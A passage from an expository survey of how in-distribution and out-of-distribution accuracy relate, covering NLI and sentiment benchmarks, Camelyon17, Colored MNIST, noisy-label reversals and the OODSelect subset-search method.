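- In sentiment analysis, the recognition of names and most of the tests for toxic comments, OOD performance rose in a straight line with ID performance.
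- In question answering, it rose slowly at first and then faster.
- In natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, it often fell and then rose, in a V shape.
- On toxic comments that an automatic attack had altered to fool classifiers, it fell steadily as ID accuracy rose.

The V-shaped example comes from ANLI, which pairs passages, mainly from Wikipedia, with statements that people wrote to fool existing models. Yuan and colleagues think that medium-sized or partly trained models first learn shortcuts, such as looking for words the two sentences share, and only later learn the task. ANLI accuracy in their plot stays between about 28% and 38%, close to the one-third expected from guessing among three answers. Gains on the rising part of the V can still be large. Going from a smaller T5 model to one with 3 billion weights raised ID accuracy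 only from 89.4% to 90.6%, but raised ANLI accuracy from 36.2% to 46.0%.

These patterns overstate how often the relation bends or reverses in ordinary use, because Yuan and colleagues chose datasets on which a fine-tuned model did badly. A model fine-tuned on Amazon product reviews scored 90.9% on held-out reviews and 92.7% on film reviews from IMDb. They left IMDb out of the benchmark and included DynaSent, a set of deliberately difficult sentences on which the model scored 47.4%.

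They also tested five specialised training methods, and none consistently beat ordinary fine-tuning. The larger gains came from bigger pretrained models given examples in the prompt. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 87.8% on the Amazon reviews, three points below the fine-tuned model, but 77.2% on DynaSent, 30 points above it. Some of that lead may have come from DynaSent examples in its training data, the contents of which nobody outside OpenAI knew.

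### From one OOD test set to another

*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* uses natural language inference to test whether models that do better on one OOD test set than their ID performance predicts also do so on others. We would expect this if some models had a general ability to cope with unfamiliar text, but would have no particular reason to expect it if only ID performance mattered.

The study fine-tuned four OPT models (2.7 to 30 billion weights) and three OLMo2 models (7 to 32 billion) on up to 128 examples from SNLI or MNLI, two large collections of sentence pairs. It removed one of the usual three answers, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy. During training, it evaluated each model on the ID test set and seven OOD sets.

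To remove the effect of ID performance, the paper fitted a curve for each OOD set that predicts a checkpoint's accuracy on that set from its ID accuracy. The residual, a checkpoint's distance above or below the curve, is a version of effective robustness. The partial correlation between two OOD sets is the correlation between their residuals across checkpoints. A positive value means checkpoints that do better on one set than their ID accuracy predicts tend to do so on the other.

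The partial correlations had no consistent sign. Two test sets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations did not become stronger with model size, and neither SNLI nor MNLI made them more consistent. During training, OPT's OOD accuracy swung widely, while OLMo2's was much steadier.

Accuracy can depend a lot on the choice of test set. The models below learned from 128 SNLI examples. SciTail uses science questions, while PAWS uses pairs of sentences that share many words but often differ in meaning.

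| Model | SNLI (ID) | MNLI | SciTail | ANLI | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 2.7B | 94.2 | 78.6 | 74.1 | 50.6 | 50.6 |
| OPT 30B | 96.1 | 86.0 | 76.8 | 53.0 | 49.7 |
| OLMo2 7B | 90.6 | 70.7 | 56.9 | 56.3 | 64.6 |
| OLMo2 32B | 98.0 | 84.1 | 60.7 | 65.4 | 69.6 |

The largest OPT and OLMo2 models were within two points of each other on SNLI, but OPT led by 16 points on SciTail and OLMo2 led by 20 on PAWS. No single ID score could predict both results. Differences in pretraining data may be responsible, as the studies of loss would suggest, but the families differ in other ways too. Within the OPT family, a model with more than ten times as many weights was 7 points more accurate on MNLI but no more accurate on PAWS.

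The partial correlations are weaker evidence than these gaps. OPT stayed close to 50% on PAWS and ANLI at every size, so its residuals there may be mostly noise, which would produce correlations of either sign. The study also covers only one task and could not establish whether the models had seen the test sets during pretraining.

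## Test sets where the correlation disappears or reverses

Image classifiers with the same in-distribution accuracy can differ as widely on new data as the OPT and OLMo2 language models did. The best-documented case comes from Camelyon17, the collection of tumour images from different hospitals.

### Tissue slides from an unseen hospital

Miller and colleagues looked into several possible reasons why classifiers with about 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from chance to 95% at the new hospital.

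One possible explanation for the variation in OOD accuracy was chance differences between training runs. The researchers trained each model ten times and averaged the results, which should shrink these differences by a factor of about three. The averaged OOD accuracies still varied widely, so some of the variation must come from the models' design or settings.

Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation. Strong augmentation reduced the variation considerably, though not completely, which is consistent with the later success of stain colour jitter.

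Miller and colleagues also suspected that the test set contributed to Camelyon17's scatter, because patches from the same slide or hospital look alike. Suppose a test set has 10,000 patches from ten slides, and a model with a true accuracy of 80% gets either all or none of a slide's patches right. The standard error of its measured accuracy is then about 13 points, compared with 0.4 points for 10,000 unrelated patches. Miller and colleagues imitated this with CIFAR-10 by replacing most of the images with altered copies of a few. Copies in the test set increased the variation in OOD accuracy far more than copies in the training set did. Some of Camelyon17's scatter may therefore be measurement error that slides from more patients would reduce.

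Whether the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy disappears depends on the models and the measure. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, in their study of how pooling hides failures, trained 944 models on Camelyon17 and tested them on data from two unseen hospitals. On the probit scale, the correlations were 0.99 at the first hospital and 0.80 at the second. The rank correlations, which use only the order of the models, were 0.81 and 0.48. A few very weak models can produce a high ordinary correlation even if ID accuracy doesn't predict the order of the good models, so the rank correlation is more useful for choosing among good models. At the second hospital, it was low enough to make ID accuracy a poor guide to that choice.

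### Colored MNIST in numbers

On Colored MNIST the correlation reverses. In DomainBed's version, a network classifies red and green digits as low or high. Colour matches the label for 90% of the digits in one training domain and 80% in the other, but for only 10% in the test domain. A quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so shape predicts the label 75% of the time in every domain. A network that used only colour would therefore be more accurate than one that used only shape in the training domains, but less accurate in the test domain.

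Assume that colour and shape err independently, and that a network follows colour on a share q of the digits where the two disagree. In the training domains, colour is right and shape wrong for 21.25% of all digits, and the opposite holds for 11.25%. In the test domain, these figures are 2.5% and 67.5%. Adding the digits on which both are right gives

ID accuracy = 75% + 10q points

OOD accuracy = 75% − 65q points

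A network that ignores colour scores 75% on both ID and OOD data. One that always follows colour scores 85% ID and 10% OOD, the same scores Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found for ERM. Between these two networks, each additional point of ID accuracy comes with a 6.5-point drop in OOD accuracy, so any optimiser or backbone that makes better use of the training data lowers OOD accuracy.

More varied training data can remove much of the problem. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that adding a fourth domain in which colour was also reversed, at −80% instead of −90%, brought accuracy in the worst domain much closer to the median. Adding a domain with colour in the usual direction, at +70%, did not.

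In Colored MNIST, the link between colour and label was deliberately reversed in the test set. But in a large survey of real datasets, Wenzel and colleagues never saw accuracy under domain shift trend downwards as ordinary test accuracy rose.

### Diverse models on real data

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, suspected that surveys like that one had not included the right models. They re-examined Camelyon17 using ten DenseNet-121 networks that the dataset's makers had trained from different random seeds. They froze all but the last layer of each network, then retrained that layer for one to ten epochs with ten more seeds, which gave 1,000 ordinary ERM models.

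To cover a wider range of behaviour, they repeated the retraining with a method that trains 24 last layers at once and pushes them apart. Its loss is

classification loss + λ × Σ (gradient of layer i · gradient of layer j)

where the sum runs over all training images and all pairs of layers. Each gradient lists how strongly the layer's highest score responds to each feature of the image. If two layers respond to the same features, the product is large and the loss goes up, so the layers learn to use different features. This produced another 24,000 models.

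Among the ERM models that shared a pretrained network, the retraining seed made little difference, but longer training tended to raise ID accuracy slightly and lower OOD accuracy. The diverse models also showed OOD accuracy falling as ID accuracy rose, over a much wider range. In several plots, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy to a peak and then fell. The pattern was not clear for every pretrained network, and for some ERM models it is visible only in enlarged plots.

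Earlier surveys could miss this, first, because they trained every model for a fixed time and put them all in one plot. Suppose that, during training, one network goes from 98.0% ID and 80% OOD accuracy to 98.2% and 76%, while another goes from 98.0% and 90% to 98.2% and 86%. Each network's OOD accuracy falls as its ID accuracy rises. But a plot of only the finished networks would show two points at 98.2% ID accuracy, one above the other, which would suggest that ID and OOD accuracy are unrelated. When Teney and colleagues kept only the models trained for ten epochs and pooled all ten networks, they got a similar vertical line, like the one Wenzel and colleagues had reported for some datasets.

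Selecting models by ID accuracy hides the pattern even more, because it discards every model with lower ID accuracy but higher accuracy elsewhere. Teney and colleagues make this objection to the backbone comparison by Angarano and colleagues, which selected models on the training domains and trained every network for a long, fixed time. They are right that such a study cannot detect a trade-off. But a team without labelled data from the new domain has to select its models in much the same way, so the study still describes the accuracy that team would get.

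They then trained standard networks on five more datasets, using ERM and several simple variants, and recorded accuracy after every epoch. Four of the five showed some inverse relation between ID and OOD accuracy. On Waterbirds and on a dataset of research papers from different years, the epoch with the best ID accuracy was usually not the one with the best OOD accuracy. The Waterbirds result is less surprising, because its ID test set contains the same misleading backgrounds as its training set, so a network that stops relying on them classifies fewer ID test images correctly.

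Teney and colleagues say it is hard to estimate how common such cases are, and they examined only Camelyon17 in depth. On that dataset, methods that build in knowledge of the task exceed both the highest ID accuracy and the highest OOD accuracy of their models. The trade-off therefore applies to the models they trained, and a well-chosen augmentation can avoid it.

### How an extra feature can help and harm

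Their explanation needs only linear regression. The correct answer y depends on a reliable feature x, and a second, spurious feature s depends on y:

y = x + r

s = y + αε

Here r and ε are independent noise terms, each with variance 1, and α sets how noisy the spurious feature is. A model that uses x alone has a mean squared error of 1 in any domain.

Suppose α is 1 in training. The best model then uses both features equally, predicting 0.5x + 0.5s, and its error on ID data falls to 0.5. In a new domain its error is

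0.25 + 0.25α²

If α rises to 3 in the new domain, the model that uses both features has an error of 2.5, compared with 1.0 for the model that ignores s. The spurious feature is still correlated with the label in the same direction but is noisier, so a correlation can cause harm without reversing. As long as α stays below about 1.7, though, the model that uses both features remains the better one, and improving ID performance still helps there.

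### Noisy labels

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that wrong labels in the training set can also reverse the slope. They made their own version of Colored MNIST, varied the share of wrong labels, and trained small networks until the networks fitted every training example. The test digits had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. With few wrong training labels, ID and OOD accuracy rose together, but with many, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose.

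They repeated the experiment with satellite images, using a version of FMoW in which the region of the world is a misleading clue to the label. They fine-tuned more than 400 networks, varying the architecture, width, learning rate and weight decay.

| Training labels | Fit to the training set | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Perfect | Positive |
| Noisy | Perfect | Negative |
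| Noisy | Imperfect | Positive, but weaker |

The last row includes networks whose training stopped early, that had stronger regularisation or that were too narrow to memorise everything. Ordinary training settings can therefore change the sign of the slope, whereas in the 2021 sweeps by Miller and colleagues they only moved networks along the line. The slope stayed positive when the labels were clean, so the misleading clue alone was not enough to reverse it. Further experiments indicated that the clue was also necessary for the reversal.

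Sanyal and colleagues explain this with nuisance features, which have nothing to do with the class. Learning what airports look like does not help a network fit a mislabelled picture of one, so it has to use something peculiar to that picture, such as a pattern of nearby fields. This barely reduces accuracy on similar images but leaves the network sensitive to details that may change elsewhere. A spurious feature increases this sensitivity because the network learns it first and makes little use of the real signal, so more of the image is in effect nuisance.

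They prove a version of this for linear classifiers. Suppose a classifier gives weight to k nuisance features, with every weight between τ and M in size. In the new domain, these features shift by random amounts with spread σ, and on average they push against the classifier's weights with strength γ. Let C be the highest score the classifier gives to any example it places in the positive class. If C is at most τγk, the probability that the shift reverses such an answer is at least

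1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

For example, if every nuisance weight is 0.1, γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 2, the shift reverses at least 22% of these answers with 50 nuisance features and at least 98.9% with 100.

The number of nuisance features can grow with the dataset. If 1% of labels are wrong, a network has to memorise 10 mislabelled images in a dataset of 1,000, but 1,000 in a dataset of 100,000. In a linear simulation with noisy labels, more training data raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered out-of-distribution accuracy. With clean labels, more data did not lower out-of-distribution accuracy.

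The theorem depends heavily on γ, the assumption that the shift opposes the weights. In Miller and colleagues' Gaussian model, the shift is nearly perpendicular to them. In the example with 100 nuisance features, shifts of 0.5 in random directions would typically change the score by only 0.5, too little to reverse a score of 2, while shifts of the same size that all oppose the weights would change it by 5. Sanyal and colleagues reply that exact perpendicularity is unlikely and that a slight alignment is enough. That is true if scores are small or there are very many nuisance features, but a broken spurious correlation is a more convincing source of alignment, and both of their image datasets had one.

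The noise in the satellite experiment was also extreme, since each label had a 50% chance of corruption. The result shows that memorising noisy labels can reverse the slope, but not that this happens at the error rates of ordinary datasets. Stopping training before the network fits every example is an easy precaution.

### The argument that benchmarks are misspecified

If spurious correlations can reverse the relation between ID and OOD accuracy, we need to explain why the two rise together on most benchmarks. One possible explanation is that real shifts rarely break such correlations. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) instead argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the benchmarks are at fault.

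1. A model that relies on a spurious correlation should do badly when that correlation changes.
2. On popular benchmarks, ERM makes no attempt to avoid spurious correlations, yet it often has the best OOD accuracy, and gains in ID accuracy usually carry over.
3. A test set can reveal reliance on a spurious correlation only if the correlation changes enough to make that reliance harmful.
4. When it does change that much, ID and OOD accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation.
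5. Most leading benchmarks have a strong positive correlation, so they are misspecified for this purpose.

An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen et al.), describes the condition in step 3 more concretely. Either the misleading correlation reverses in the new domain, or its signal becomes much weaker relative to the noise. The correlation reverses in Colored MNIST, while the regression example above meets the condition through noise once α exceeds about 1.7.

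Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* illustrates the problem using the example of cows on grass and camels on sand. A network that identifies cows by the grass will do well on photographs from another country if the cows there also stand on grass. The photographs may look quite different, and the test may count as OOD, but it doesn't penalise the network for relying on the background.

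Few existing datasets pass. In experiments by Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, seven widely used test sets, including sketches from PACS, toxic comments from CivilComments and both Camelyon17 hospitals, have ID–OOD correlations between 0.80 and 0.99, so all seven would fail on that measure. Camelyon17's second hospital comes closest to passing, with a rank correlation of only 0.48. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend building better datasets by looking for natural interventions, which are events, such as a pandemic, that abruptly change how the data arises.

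Steps 3 to 5 are logically sound if the theory's assumptions hold. They imply that a benchmark with a strong correlation is a poor detector of spurious correlations, but not that a benchmark with a weak correlation is a good one. The correlation could also be weak because every network fails in the new domain, for example, or because the test set contains too few independent images.

The result also depends on which models are plotted. Early in training, a network on Colored MNIST might improve from 50% to 75% in every domain by learning shape, and only later start using colour. If most of the plotted networks were half-trained, they would show a positive correlation even on a test set that fully reverses the colours. An audit therefore has to check the accurate models separately, because an overall correlation can hide a peak like the one Teney and colleagues found.

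### OODSelect

A reversal could also go unnoticed because a test set mixes images on which better models do better with images on which they do worse. Teney and colleagues had already pointed to CIFAR-10-Neg, a set of CIFAR-like images on which classifiers with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues introduced OODSelect, which automatically searches for subsets where this happens.

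It starts with a large table that records whether each model classified each OOD image correctly. The user chooses a subset size S, and every image gets a weight between 0 and 1. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to minimise

correlation between ID and selected OOD accuracy + λ(S − sum of the weights)²

The first term selects for images on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse. The second keeps the subset close to the chosen size. The models' ID accuracies and answers do not change.

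A search through thousands of images could find a negative correlation by chance, so the researchers used 60% of the models to select the images, 20% to tune the search and the other 20% to calculate the final correlations. The table gives the largest subset in which they found a correlation of −0.3 or lower, their threshold for a reversal. "Rank" means the rank correlation.

| Test set | Full size | Correlation (rank), full set | Largest reversed subset | Correlation (rank), subset |
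|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 (0.84) | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 (−0.32) |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 0.98 (0.90) | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 (−0.73) |
| Camelyon17, second hospital | 146,722 | 0.80 (0.48) | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 (+0.28) |
| VLCS, LabelMe | 2,656 | 0.95 (0.61) | 800 (30%) | −0.33 (−0.43) |
| Camelyon17, first hospital | 129,838 | 0.99 (0.81) | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 (−0.28) |
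| Terra Incognita, one camera | 6,122 | 0.89 (0.60) | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 (−0.54) |
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 0.81 (0.67) | 250 (6%) | −0.30 (+0.35) |

The chest X-rays are the strongest example. Models learned from four collections of X-rays to tell whether an image shows any abnormality, and were tested on a fifth. On a subset containing most of the test images, models with higher ID accuracy did worse. In that subset, 68% of patients had certain conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs, compared with 61% in the full test set. The mix of sexes and races also differed.

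Random subsets kept the positive correlation of the full set. Subsets of the most unusual images, measured by distance from the training images in CLIP's feature space, usually had a positive correlation too. The images that cause the reversal are therefore not simply the ones that look least like the training data.

The rank correlations weaken the results for PACS and Camelyon17's second hospital. They are positive even in the selected subset, so a few extreme models probably account for the reversal. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues say their conclusions are the same with either measure, which is true for the chest X-rays and CivilComments. For the sketches, which matter most to the team in the running example, there is little sign that better models do worse on any sizeable group.

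### Whether the subsets hold for other models

Miller and colleagues had warned that their line can fail if someone chooses the shift after seeing the models, and OODSelect does something similar. Testing on held-out models partly addresses this concern, but many of those models are closely related to the ones used to select the images. The OODSelect researchers therefore also used different architecture families for selection and testing, such as ResNets for selection and vision transformers for testing. On the chest X-rays, the reversal became weaker but did not disappear, which indicates that the subset does not depend solely on the quirks of particular networks.

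All of these models learned from the same training data. Vision-language models that classified the images zero-shot instead showed positive correlations on the selected subsets of every image dataset, ranging from 0.62 on VLCS to 0.94 on the chest X-rays and 1.00 on Camelyon17. The researchers caution that this doesn't mean such models are robust, because both test sets may be equally unfamiliar to them, or equally familiar. The positive correlations do suggest that the reversal comes from what the other models learned in training and is not a fixed property of the images.

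Another possible explanation is that the selected images have wrong labels. On a mislabelled X-ray, a perfect classifier is always marked wrong, while a classifier that guesses is marked right half the time. Better models would then do worse on a subset full of mislabelled images. But zero-shot models should show the same pattern if they can do the task at all, and they don't. As a check, the researchers selected the images that models misclassified most often, and the correlation there was usually near zero. At Camelyon17's second hospital, however, the rank correlation was −0.74 on the 2,500 most often misclassified patches and +0.26 on the 2,500 that OODSelect chose. Difficulty or bad labels may explain that case better than a spurious correlation does.

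The size of a subset is also easy to misread. Consider an invented test set of 1,000 images and two models.

| Images | Number | Weaker model gets right | Stronger model gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for both | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Favour the stronger model | 250 | 125 | 225 |
| Favour the weaker model | 150 | 90 | 45 |

On the full set, the stronger model has an accuracy of 87.0% and the weaker model 81.5%. If OODSelect drops the 250 images in the middle row, the weaker model does better on the other 750, by 92% to 86%. This subset is three-quarters of the test set, but the weaker model does better on only 15% of the full set. The subset includes the 600 easy images because they don't affect the comparison. So the 77% figure for the chest X-rays does not mean that a spurious correlation misleads the better models on 77% of patients.

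Each subset is also a list of specific images, so a hospital can't use it to decide which future patients are at risk unless someone works out what the images have in common. The researchers had language models describe the differences, but the descriptions were inconsistent. For PACS, where the selected images were all sketches, the descriptions included "extreme weather conditions".

### Flawed benchmark or fair sample

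The two papers led by Salaudeen seem to disagree about whether test sets contain harmful changes in spurious correlations. One argues that most test sets lack such changes, and the other finds the changes inside them. Both can be right if the harmful cases are a minority hidden by average accuracy. In that case, a benchmark may need only a finer breakdown of its results rather than replacement.

Researchers disagree about what a good benchmark should contain. *NICO++* (2023) presents as a strength that its images vary greatly between domains while the relation between image and label changes very little. Such a dataset is likely to be uninformative by the standard of Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues. *OoD Bench* (2022) offers a way to resolve this by measuring two kinds of shift separately. Diversity shift introduces new kinds of image, such as the sketches in PACS, and correlation shift changes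 which features go with which labels, as in Colored MNIST. A model's score on one kind is a poor guide to its score on the other, so neither sort of benchmark can replace the other.

A defender of the existing benchmarks can reply that nobody designed the new hospital or the later satellite images to favour ERM. If a shortcut still works there, using it makes the model more accurate, and a benchmark that penalised it would misrepresent the task. Wenzel and colleagues take the related view that a correlation that holds across domains in aggregate is not really spurious.

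Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues answer that a harmful association can be common enough to persist in almost any natural sample. They give the example of occupation and gender, where a system that infers one from the other may be right on average in every new dataset and still be wrong for the same people each time. In medicine, the model with the higher average accuracy at a new hospital can be the worse one for a particular group of patients.

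Which side is right depends on what the test is for. A natural test set without reversed correlations gives a fair estimate of average accuracy under similar shifts, which is most of what a team labelling sketches needs to know. But high accuracy on it is weak evidence that a model has learned the right features, and cannot be used to predict what will happen if a correlation later disappears or reverses. One natural test set is also a small sample, since even Camelyon17's two unseen hospitals gave very different rank correlations.
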